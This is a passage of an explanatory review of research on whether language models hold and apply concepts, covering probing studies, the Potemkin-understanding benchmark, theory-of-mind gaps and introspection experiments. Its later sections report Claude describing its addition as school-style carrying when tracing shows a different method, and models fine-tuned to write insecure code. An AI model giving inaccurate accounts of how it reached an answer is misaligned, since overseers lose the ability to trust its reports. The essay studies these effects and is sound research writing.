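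If this explanation is right, strengthening the signal for the true position should help. Doing so raised the share of ordinary test rides with only legal moves from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success on detours from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. The network still failed on more than a quarter of the detours, even when the researchers supplied its location.

The networks trained on shortest routes did much worse. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 percent of intersections to the same standard in one of them and 17.1 percent in another, and neither network completed more than 0.2 percent of detours. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion seems right for those networks but wrong for the one trained on random walks. The networks trained on shortest routes probably did worse because efficient routes give a network little information about streets that a sensible driver would avoid.

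Beckmann and colleagues conclude that a network can have an accurate internal representation and still make mistakes. This is a problem for anyone who infers from a model's mistakes that it lacks a concept, or from the presence of a feature that the model will use the concept when it should. Michael Lepori and colleagues found something similar in 2026 in language models, which sometimes formed a representation from information in the prompt but failed to use it when a task called for it.

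### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Isaac Newton explained them. Newton showed that the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, a law that also explains falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues based a test on this history in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network to predict the paths of planets, which it did accurately, and then examined whether it had learned anything like Newton's law.

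The researchers trained the network further on a new but related task to see how it extrapolated. If it had organised its knowledge around masses, positions and velocities, it should have used them for the new task too. When they trained it to predict the force on a planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which changed depending on which part of the data they used. They concluded that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

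The network didn't need to know about forces to predict orbits, because it could work out a planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its failure shows that a network can predict accurately without finding a general explanation, though it might still find one if its training required it. The experiment is also little evidence of whether a chatbot comprehends gravity. A chatbot's training data includes many textbooks that state Newton's law, so a test of its comprehension should check whether it can apply the law it states.

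The result is still a useful contrast with the Othello network. Predicting legal moves in Othello is very hard without tracking the discs, so training pushed the network towards representing the board. A network can predict orbits using a shortcut. If this explains the difference, a language model should represent a concept well where shortcuts fail, and perhaps poorly where they work.

### Comparisons with human concepts

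A model could represent birds consistently and still group them differently from people. In the 2025 study *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models' representations with data from classic psychology experiments on how people sort things into categories and how typical they consider each member. The models' representations formed broad categories much like the human ones, so robins were near other birds. But they captured little of people's judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a much better example of a bird than a penguin.

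Shani and colleagues explained this as a difference in how people and models trade compression against detail. A system compresses information when it treats similar things as the same. By their measure, the models compressed more efficiently than people, who kept distinctions that looked wasteful but may be useful for other purposes. For example, someone who wants to know whether a bird will fly away needs to distinguish penguins from robins. However, the study mostly compared representations of single words, and a model may draw finer distinctions when it processes a whole sentence.

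Also in 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues asked models to rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated on the same scales. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is. Others concerned sight, smell or touch, or how much people use their hands or feet with it. The models' ratings matched people's most closely on the non-sensory scales, less closely on the sensory ones, and least closely on those about movement. Models trained on images as well as text did better on scales related to vision. These results support part of Bender and Koller's argument, because text alone seems to provide less information about what a flower is like to smell or hold. But they count against the stronger claim that text provides no meaning, unless agreement with people on the non-sensory scales has nothing to do with meaning.

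Brain imaging allows a comparison that does not depend on ratings. For *When word order matters* (2025, revised May 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences, including "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Swapping the cameraman and the director keeps the same words but changes who did what to whom. The researchers measured how similar each pair of sentences was in the brain scans and in several kinds of computer model, then checked whether the same pairs were similar in both.

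For sentences designed to share most of their words, a model that ignored word order had a correlation of −0.204 with activity in the brain's language areas. Transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, averaged −0.045, and a hybrid model that explicitly recorded each word's role had a correlation of 0.070. The transformers' representations of sentences with swapped roles tended to be too similar. Fodor and colleagues concluded that transformers do not combine words and roles into a representation of the sentence in the way the brain does.

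Fodor and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM may still be able to tell who brought the equipment. When they asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning, its ratings correlated with those of human volunteers at 0.838, higher than any other method they tried. The hybrid model also used GPT-4 to identify the roles. The brain data are hard to interpret because people's own ratings had a correlation of about zero with the scans. A poor match with brain activity is therefore weak evidence that a system has missed the meaning of a sentence, although it may show that the system represents that meaning differently.

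### What evidence would count

None of these comparisons establishes how closely a model's representation must resemble a person's concept to count as one. A January 2026 preprint, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, recommends the methods scientists use to study animals and infants, which Melanie Mitchell also favours, and those they use to study people with brain injuries. It suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns could reveal what we mean by "concept".

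The pattern of failures can indicate whether different tasks rely on the same knowledge. People with semantic dementia, a brain disease, gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. A patient who draws a duck from memory may give it four legs, because the patient still knows what most animals look like but has lost what is particular to ducks. The same loss tends to appear when the patient tries to name a duck or choose the right picture, which is evidence that all these tasks relied on one body of knowledge.

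Researchers can look for the same thing in a language model by suppressing a feature instead of amplifying it. Suppose that without the bridge feature, the model could no longer name the bridge from a description, give its colour or plan a walk across it, but could still do all this for other bridges. That would be good evidence that the feature worked as a concept of that particular bridge. If the model lost only the name, the feature would be closer to a label. The test would also have to include tasks not used to find the feature, since a feature chosen for its effect on one kind of sentence might affect little else.

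## Whether models can apply the concepts they define

To test whether a language model can apply a concept, a tester can ask it for a definition and then set tasks that require the concept. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) did this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ends in "out", it chooses "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it seems to recognise that they do not.

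### Why an exam for people may not work for models

An exam covers a tiny fraction of the questions an examiner could ask, yet we infer from a good result that the student understands the subject. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, we can do this because people misunderstand concepts in few and predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake.

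Formally, they define X as the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns each string a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it is not. One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a person might have. A keystone is a minimal set of strings, S, such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*. A person who judges every string in a keystone correctly must therefore interpret the concept correctly.

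Suppose people had only three ideas of what a haiku is: the correct one (lines of five, seven and five syllables), a mistaken 5-8-5 version, and the idea that any three-line poem will do. If we show them a real haiku and ask whether it is one, those with the 5-8-5 idea will answer wrongly, but those who accept any three lines will answer correctly. If we show them a poem with three lines of four syllables, the results are reversed. Only people with the correct idea answer both questions correctly, so the two questions together form a keystone. Now imagine a model that accepts every 5-7-5 poem unless it mentions a cat. If neither test poem mentions a cat, the model answers both questions correctly but still wrongly rejects every haiku that mentions one. No person has this idea, so no examiner would think to test for it. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term potemkin for each input that a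 model gets wrong despite passing the keystone.

It follows that an exam designed for people is a valid test of models if models can interpret concepts only in the ways that people can. A single potemkin shows that this condition fails. A model that gets 95 percent of a random sample of exam questions right should still do about as well on other questions from the same source, but we can no longer infer that it will do well at anything else. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer made the same point less formally when they doubted that success on a law exam shows that a model could advise a client.

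The argument depends on knowing which questions form a keystone for people, and the definitions above give no way to identify them. In their experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues mostly relied on one question, which asked for a definition of the concept.

### Seven models and 32 concepts

The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 percent of the 224 definitions correct. They then measured how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly.

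In the classification task, the model had to decide whether something was an example of the concept. The literary examples included recent competition poems that the models could not have seen in training, and economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. The test cases for biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists judged whether each post showed a particular bias. In the generation task, the model had to produce an example that met extra constraints. In the editing task, the model had to change something so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

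The potemkin rate is the proportion of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (The main results table in the published version prints 0.44 for classification, which appears to be a misprint. The appendix gives 0.55, and that matches the average of the seven models' scores.)

The models misclassified 27.5 percent of the examples. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that 1 would correspond to guessing, which gets half the examples wrong. The doubled figure can be read as the share of answers a model didn't know, since a model that knew 45 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would get 27.5 percent wrong. But they did not double the rates for generation and editing, so classification looks like the hardest of the three tasks even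 though the models made the fewest errors on it.

Averaging the seven models' raw error rates within each domain reveals large differences that the overall figures conceal:

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, the models were much better at recognising examples than at producing them. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task, but these tasks required more than understanding the concept. A prompt might ask for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and exactly two Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off). Someone who understands Pareto optimality might need several attempts. A prompt for a literary technique might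 also require dialogue, the theme of friendship and the word "gravity", and a response could use the technique correctly but break one of these constraints. The overall rate for editing mostly reflects game theory, since 630 of the 791 edits came from that domain.

For psychological biases, the models were worse at classification than at generation, perhaps partly because the correct answers were less certain. It takes judgement to decide whether an angry post about a relative shows catastrophising or a reasonable fear, and the three psychologists did not have to be unanimous.

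Other mistakes are harder to excuse. One model correctly defined a slant rhyme as a pair of words that sound similar without fully rhyming, then gave "glow" and "leather" as an example. GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. But when asked to complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a wrong answer, even though any length between 5 and 9 would have worked.

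### Whether people would do better

In 1989, Shlomo Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus reported that many college students who correctly defined a mathematical function did not use the definition when deciding whether particular examples were functions. They relied instead on a mental picture of what functions usually look like. Mancoridis and colleagues write that we have faith that people who can clearly define a haiku understand what one is, but this finding gives us reason to doubt that. If people can learn a definition without being able to apply it, then a correct definition does not establish understanding, and a model that defines a concept but fails to apply it may be doing something people also do.

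Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring a model to classify up to four examples correctly, then checking whether it gets ten more right. Models got all ten right for 19 percent of the concepts they had defined correctly, and for 40 percent of those for which they had also classified four examples correctly. So a model could often pass a fuller test, of the kind a teacher might use, and still make mistakes in applying the concept. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard. A person who answered 90 percent of such questions correctly, with random mistakes, would meet it only 35 percent of the time.

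We can't compare the models with people, because the researchers did not give people the tasks. They argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they chose their examples to show mistakes that people would not typically make. "Glow" and "leather" show that a model can fail in a strange way, but not how many of the failures were strange. People who could define the concepts would probably have done better on many of these tasks, though nobody has measured by how much.

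### Models that disagree with themselves

A model would be wrong but consistent if it wrote haiku in a 5-8-5 pattern and then classified those poems as haiku. To test for this consistency, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether each of its answers was an example of the concept. They doubled the rate of disagreement to get an incoherence score, on which 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means no better than guessing.

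The average score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves 11 percent of the time. GPT-4o had the highest score, at 0.64, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.62. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had the lowest, at 0.02 (0.03 in the preprint by Mancoridis and colleagues). They conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. That seems a fair description of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted themselves in almost a third of cases, but the other seven models did so in at most 9 percent.

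A low score is only weak evidence of comprehension, though. When asked for a slant rhyme with no extra constraints, a model can produce the most familiar one, which it will also recognise easily. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 for incoherence but failed about half of the editing tasks. A high score can also be hard to interpret. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than guessing, although it misclassified only 21 percent of the examples the economics students wrote. Confusion about the concepts wouldn't easily explain both results.

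Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic test that could work for any subject. They gave a model a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. If the model answered correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and rewrote each answer to include a subtle error. The same model then graded both versions in separate queries. The researchers counted a potemkin whenever it rejected an original answer or accepted an altered one. This happened 31 percent of the time, and they doubled that figure to give a potemkin rate of 0.62.

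They describe the measured rate as a lower bound on the true rate. Whenever a model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood the concept either when it answered or when it graded, depending on whether the rejection was correct. The measure misses cases where the model accepts its own wrong answer.

This reasoning treats every mistake as a misunderstanding. In the paper's example, a model is told that one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answers that the two people are third cousins, but when acting as a grader it labels them second cousins. The grader may not understand what a third cousin is, or it may have miscounted a generation, as people often do. Disagreement could also arise because the model wrote the question badly, or because an attempt to introduce an error left the answer correct.

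The grader was told to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was "completely correct", which could have raised the rate further. Suppose a grader understood every concept and caught every altered answer, but rejected 60 percent of the originals for small omissions. Since half the answers were originals, it would give the unexpected verdict 30 percent of the time, and the potemkin rate would be 0.60. The true rate of misunderstanding could therefore be higher or lower than 0.62.

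Across the nine models, scores on the two automatic tests have a correlation of about −0.5. If both tests measured a lack of comprehension, we would expect the same models to do badly on both. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the most coherent models but had the worst rate on the grading test, 0.86, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the least coherent and had the best rate, 0.36. The benchmark with examples written or labelled by people is much better evidence than either test.

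### An illusion, or abilities that come apart

In 2023, before the potemkin study, Peter West and colleagues described a similar gap, which they called the generative AI paradox. They found that models such as GPT-4 could match or outperform people at producing text and images, but did worse than people at answering questions about such material or choosing between examples of it. This is surprising because most people can recognise a good sonnet long before they can write one. The potemkin results for psychological biases fit West's pattern, because the models generated examples more reliably than they classified them, but the reverse was true for game theory. So neither ability is reliably stronger in models, at least when the tasks differ this much in difficulty.

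*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to calling any of this an illusion. It argues that the abilities that come with understanding a concept are less integrated in models than in people. On this view, GPT-4o has a real ability to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, but that doesn't guarantee it can write a poem that follows one. This is close to Beckmann and Queloz's description of a model as a mixture of mechanisms that mostly work alone. It also describes GPT-4o better than the comparison with a sham village, which has nothing behind the front. But comprehension requires applying a concept consistently as well as explaining it, so GPT-4o would fall short of comprehension on either description.

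Models may be less able to define concepts than a 94.2 percent success rate suggests. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could judge definitions instead of writing them. The models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context, but they had trouble noticing when a definition was incomplete, and they rejected some correct definitions because they made false connections between ideas. The researchers blame pretraining, which they say rewards a model for learning which words occur together rather than what the words mean. They arrived at this explanation after their results contradicted an earlier theory, so it still needs to be tested.

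### Zhang's argument from architecture

Zhang (2025) offers a more detailed explanation in *Comprehension Without Competence*, whose title reverses Dennett's phrase. He says a model comprehends a procedure if it can explain the procedure flawlessly, so he uses "comprehension" to mean only the ability to state a rule and "competence" to mean the ability to carry it out.

His main example is whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger because 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place, which supports the opposite answer. It also calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. The right answer is −0.79, and we get 0.21 if we borrow 1 from the ones place and forget to reduce the ones digit. GPT-4o also chose 9.11 and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet when asked how to compare decimals, both models correctly said to line up the decimal points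 and compare the digits from left to right. Claude even illustrated the method with the same two numbers and compared them correctly.

Zhang attributes such failures to three features of LLMs, the first of which is how they represent tokens. A model's initial representation of a token is a kind of average over all the contexts in which the token occurs, and "9.11" can be part of a date or a version number as well as a decimal. Zhang argues that the model therefore can't reliably treat it as a number. He supports this with an analysis of embeddings and with a 2024 study by Sean McLeish and colleagues, who greatly improved a network's arithmetic by changing how it encoded the positions of digits. Researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce found more direct evidence in 2024. When Llama 3.1 wrongly judged 9.11 to be greater than 9.8, neurons associated with dates and Bible verses were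 active, and switching off such neurons often corrected the answer.

Zhang also argues that a model's attention components can pick out the numbers and the operation in a calculation, but that its MLPs, which have to produce the result, can only approximate exact operations by fitting patterns. He tracked calculations through a model's layers, and he cites a 2024 study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who found that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general method.

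The evidence shows that models often approximate, but not that they have to. Zhang's analysis focuses on MLPs built from units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If a network represents two numbers by their size, one such unit can compare them exactly by subtracting the second from the first. For 9.9 and 9.11 it outputs 0.79, and any output above zero means that the first number is larger. A big enough network of these units can also reproduce any operation exactly over a limited range of whole numbers. Two results count against Zhang on this point. McLeish's network did much better with the same kind of MLPs once the digits' positions were easier to use, and Claude compared 9.90 and 9.11 correctly in its own explanation.

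Zhang's third claim fits the example best. He argues that a model trained on next-token prediction learns to imitate explanations of a method and uses of it as two kinds of text, and that this training provides no way for the explanations to guide the uses. As evidence, he plots a model's internal representations of instructions and calculations in two dimensions, where they form separate groups. He acknowledges that the plotting method may leave out important structure. The separation would also be unsurprising in a model that did connect the two, since instructions are mostly words and calculations are mostly digits. Experiments like Transluce's would be better evidence. If researchers disabled what a model uses to explain decimal comparison and its answers to such comparisons stayed the same, that would support Zhang's claim.

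Zhang limits his argument to models without external tools or written reasoning, and he accepts that both help. For example, a model can work out 23 × 17 by writing that 23 × 10 is 230, that 23 × 7 is 161, and that the sum is 391. Models also do better on some tasks, including the disputed Tower of Hanoi puzzle, when they write a program and let a computer run it. In 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that intermediate steps greatly extend the range of problems a transformer can solve in principle. Zhang nevertheless argues that such methods compensate for the underlying defect without curing it.

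This distinction makes sense for tools, because a model can get the right product from a calculator without being able to multiply. It is much less convincing for written reasoning. Most people need paper to multiply three-digit numbers, and we don't conclude that they can't apply the method they learned at school. A chain of thought also provides the link that Zhang says is missing, since a method the model has written down becomes part of its input for the next step. His argument therefore applies to what a model does without writing out its reasoning. He thinks reasoning models likely face similar constraints, but he needs further evidence to show this.

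### When the rule is already in front of the model

Nobody appears to have repeated the potemkin benchmark on the leading models of 2026. Several newer studies instead test whether models use relevant knowledge after being given it or writing it out.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined an agent that plays poker. A player deciding whether to match a bet should compare the chance of winning with the pot odds, the cost of matching the bet as a share of the resulting pot. If matching the bet costs 20 chips and brings the pot to 100, a player with more than a 20 percent chance of winning should match it. The agent had to write down its estimated chance, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. In 33.4 percent of the errors, it stated the right rule and plausible numbers, then made a decision that did not follow from them. The researchers checked each decision against the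 agent's own figures, so this result doesn't depend on their judgment of how to play. In most of the remaining errors, the agent had badly misjudged its chance of winning or the decision was a close call.

The agent was too cautious, whereas we might expect an agent that couldn't apply the rule to err in both directions. When the researchers told it to apply the rule mechanically, it went against the rule less often, but 96.4 percent of the remaining misapplications were still on the cautious side. This looks more like a competing tendency that outweighs the rule than a failure to understand it, though writing down the rule was still not enough to make the agent follow it.

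*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark published in November, separates knowledge from application more systematically. It includes sets of questions that require the same knowledge but increasing skill in applying it. Among three Korean models, failures of application accounted for 37.3 percent of all failures at the lowest level and 76.9 percent at the highest, while the share due to missing knowledge fell from 41.8 to 14.3 percent. When the prompt supplied the knowledge, seven of eight models answered at least 83.3 percent of the middle-level questions correctly. At the highest level, accuracy ranged from 62.7 to 94.3 percent, and it rose by 2.9 to 15.3 points when the prompt also stated how the knowledge applied. These models therefore do show a gap between having knowledge and applying it, but the gap was small in the best of them once they had the facts.

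### Knowing what someone believes

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) compares how well LLMs recognise what someone believes with how well they use that belief to predict what the person will do.

The clearest results come from SimpleToM, a benchmark by Yuling Gu and colleagues. In one of its stories, a woman in a supermarket picks up a can of crisps that are mouldy inside and walks to the till. A model has to identify whether she knows about the mould, predict whether she will pay or report it, and judge whether paying would be reasonable. Llama 3.1 8B identified the character's state of mind correctly in 99.4 percent of such stories, but it predicted the character's behaviour correctly in only 28.9 percent and judged it correctly in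 26.2 percent.

Each question had two possible answers, so a model that couldn't connect the belief with the behaviour could still have guessed and been right half the time. Llama did much worse, so it must usually have favoured the wrong answer, probably because it predicted what someone who knew about the mould would do. Saxena and colleagues noticed this type of mistake when they reviewed the models' errors. A child who makes it in a classic test of theory of mind usually gets the question about the belief wrong too, but Llama almost never did.

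Across the three models tested, accuracy on SimpleToM was between 21.0 and 71.9 percentage points higher for recognition than for application. The difference was much smaller on the OpenToM benchmark, ranging from −0.8 to 8.5 points. On DynToM, which follows people's changing beliefs over time, one model did 7.3 points better on application. But unlike SimpleToM, these two benchmarks don't ask matching questions about the same belief, and a small gap can also mean that a model is poor at both tasks. Llama, for instance, answered only 15.9 percent of DynToM's application questions correctly.

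Saxena and colleagues then tested whether the models lacked the ability to apply a belief or had it but didn't use it. A reminder of the character's mental state raised Llama's accuracy at predicting behaviour on SimpleToM from 28.9 to 63.2 percent. Adding a brief round of training on a related question brought it to 69.7 percent. Examples with answers helped almost as much with predicting behaviour, but lowered its accuracy at judging behaviour from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. The reminder contained nothing that Llama couldn't already recognise, so at least some of the failure came from not using that information. Still, 63.2 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The reminder seems to have removed much of the bias towards the wrong answer without making Llama reliable.

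The three models were small (7 to 20 billion weights), and the tests were all multiple-choice. Gu and colleagues had earlier found the same kind of gap in GPT-4o, then a leading model, so small size is not the whole explanation. On DynToM, Saxena and colleagues went further than a reminder by giving the models tables of the characters' mental states. The best model still answered only 42.2 percent of the questions correctly, and the worst 14.5 percent. Many of the questions were about how one state led to another, so a model couldn't answer them by looking up a single entry.

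## Whether models can state the knowledge they use

The poker agent stated a rule that it did not follow. Models also use methods without stating them, and the best-known example is a simple sum. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Two groups of features worked in parallel. The model had not memorised the answer, and it did not seem to use the method taught in school.

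One group estimated the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other group found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature that worked like one entry in a memorised addition table, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Later features combined the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate could have been wrong by as much as 4 without changing the answer, because the next candidates, 85 and 105, are each ten away from 95.

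When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced how it produced the answer in that conversation, and found the same two paths as before. Anthropic suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to do the addition itself without such help. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the method. The tracing captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so it could have missed some carrying, but it did find a method that the explanation left out.

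The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active outside sums, in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation where the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume from a starting point of 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. One mechanism therefore contributes to answers in very different contexts, as Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires. This is good evidence that Claude has tacit knowledge of addition, but its account of that knowledge is wrong.

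### Rotating numbers and carrying digits

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three other models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a generalised helix. The helix combines a straight line, which records a number's size, with four circles, on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The representation of a number *a* therefore combines *a* with cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), where *T* is 2, 5, 10 or 100.

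The model in effect adds two numbers by adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle that repeats every 10 steps are 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 steps, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The small network that learned clock arithmetic used the same method.

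Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J used the helix by giving it one sum and replacing its activations for the first number with values calculated from the helix for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real activations for that number. The helix therefore contains most of what the model needs for addition, though the helix values worked less well on tasks such as integer division. People rarely describe addition as rotation, so a model that learned to explain sums from human text would have had almost no examples to imitate.

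Carrying is harder to find inside a model. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that probes could read carries and digits from successive layers of Llama 3 8B. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds that models use largely independent circuits for each digit position, and suggests that a separate mechanism handles carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that models use a shortcut, predicting carries by looking only one digit ahead. This usually works for two numbers. But in 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on a carry from the units, which the shortcut ignores. The shortcut fails more often when there are more numbers to add.

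A model can do better by writing the steps down. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared versions of the model Olmo-3-7B from successive points in post-training. Probes could read arithmetic carries from the model's activations, but Dalton could not reliably control the answer by changing them. In the final version, one method of swapping a carry produced the predicted answer in 12.5 percent of 64 pairs of problems, and another method never did. The methods may have changed the wrong part of the activations, or the model may not have relied on those carries.

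Written carries seemed to matter more. In the final version, blocking the model's access to a line about a carry changed its later predictions more than blocking a random line did. Earlier versions also became more accurate when Dalton gave them the final version's written reasoning. So a model that says "I carried the 1" could be right when it has written out the sum, even if the same claim would be false when it answers immediately.

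### Stating a rule learned from examples

Anthropic's researchers needed hours to understand how a model processed even a short prompt. Teaching a model a known rule and then asking it to state the rule is much quicker. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, gave models strings of five words to label as true or false. One rule was that the string had to contain the word "lizard". They also included difficult cases, such as strings with a misspelling or a translation of the key word, to check that a model was following the intended rule and not a similar one. These cases help with the problem Shanks and St. John raised about experiments on people.

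Sherburn and colleagues put labelled examples in the prompt and asked each model to state the three rules it followed best. GPT-4 was right 72 percent of the time, GPT-3 7 percent, and a smaller version of GPT-3 1 percent. But GPT-4 could have worked out the rules from the examples, as a person could. Its success therefore shows that it could state a rule that fitted its labels, and not necessarily that it had access to whatever produced those labels.

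GPT-3 did not follow most of the rules reliably, so Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on this one task. It then labelled more than 90 percent of strings correctly for ten rules, including the difficult cases, but did not state the rule correctly in any of 200 tests. After more training on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten. Training it to produce only "True" or "False" might have made it worse at writing sentences, but the training on explanations should have helped with that. GPT-3 therefore seems to have been unable to state these rules. But it was a 2020 model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and other models soon did better on a harder version of the task.

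### Facts and habits that the training data never states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, removed the examples from the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance or direction between known cities and an unknown place with a name like "City 50337". Each known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown place, so no single statement identified it. They then asked the model which city it was, without letting it write out any reasoning. The model named the right city, such as Paris, 56 percent of the time. Drawing conclusions from facts seen only in training is called out-of-context reasoning.

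The model could also use the answer to choose a typical food of the unknown city. It gave the right food an average probability of 57 percent when the other options came from neighbouring countries. In another task, the researchers trained it on individual input-output pairs from functions with meaningless names. It could then write correct definitions of most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, and work out an input from an output. Other models saw only the results of individual coin flips. A model trained on a coin that landed heads 80 percent of the time gave 80 percent a higher probability than a model trained on a 70 percent coin did, although telling the two coins apart with much confidence takes at least about 120 flips.

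GPT-3.5 did worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of training the model. So the trained model probably worked out the hidden fact during training, rather than recalling the examples and solving the puzzle when it was asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. The ability was still unreliable, because GPT-3.5 had trouble with more complicated functions and did only slightly better than the baseline when it had to combine two functions it had learned separately.

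GPT-3.5 may have been able to name the city because training linked "City 50337" to the model's representation of Paris, which was already connected to the word "Paris" and to French food. In that case, the model would not have needed a special ability to examine itself. Claude may have been unable to describe its own addition because the two paths it uses have no common name and the standard explanation of addition would be a likely answer instead.

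Jan Betley and colleagues extended the experiment from facts to habits in 2025. They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky options or writing insecure code, without describing it. Macar and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that one of these models, trained on insecure code, could then state, "The code I write is insecure", although it had not been trained to describe itself.

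A later study suggests the mechanism may be simple. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest weight change the usual fine-tuning method allows, was enough to make a model describe its new habit. Adding one fixed direction to the activations could reproduce the whole effect. Perhaps training pushes the model towards a concept such as carelessness, which changes both its code and its description of itself. The description would then have the same cause as the behaviour, even if the model had never examined its behaviour. But the change was specific to each kind of habit, so a general shift towards describing itself as bad would not explain it.

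### Reporting how much each factor counted

Also in 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report how much weight they gave each factor in a decision, which is much harder to guess than a familiar habit such as risk-taking. They fine-tuned models to choose between things such as flats on behalf of imaginary people, according to randomly generated weights. The models saw only the choices, but could report the weights fairly accurately.

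Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models. In one case the model chose between two washing machines for Gregor Samsa, the man who turns into an insect in Kafka's story. Each machine had five attributes, scaled from 0 to 1, and the correct choice was the machine with the higher weighted sum. Suppose noise had a weight of −80, price had a weight of −20, and the other attributes were equal. On noise and price, a quiet, expensive machine with values of 0.2 and 0.9 would score −34, and a loud, cheap one with values of 0.7 and 0.1 would score −58, so the quiet one would be the correct choice.

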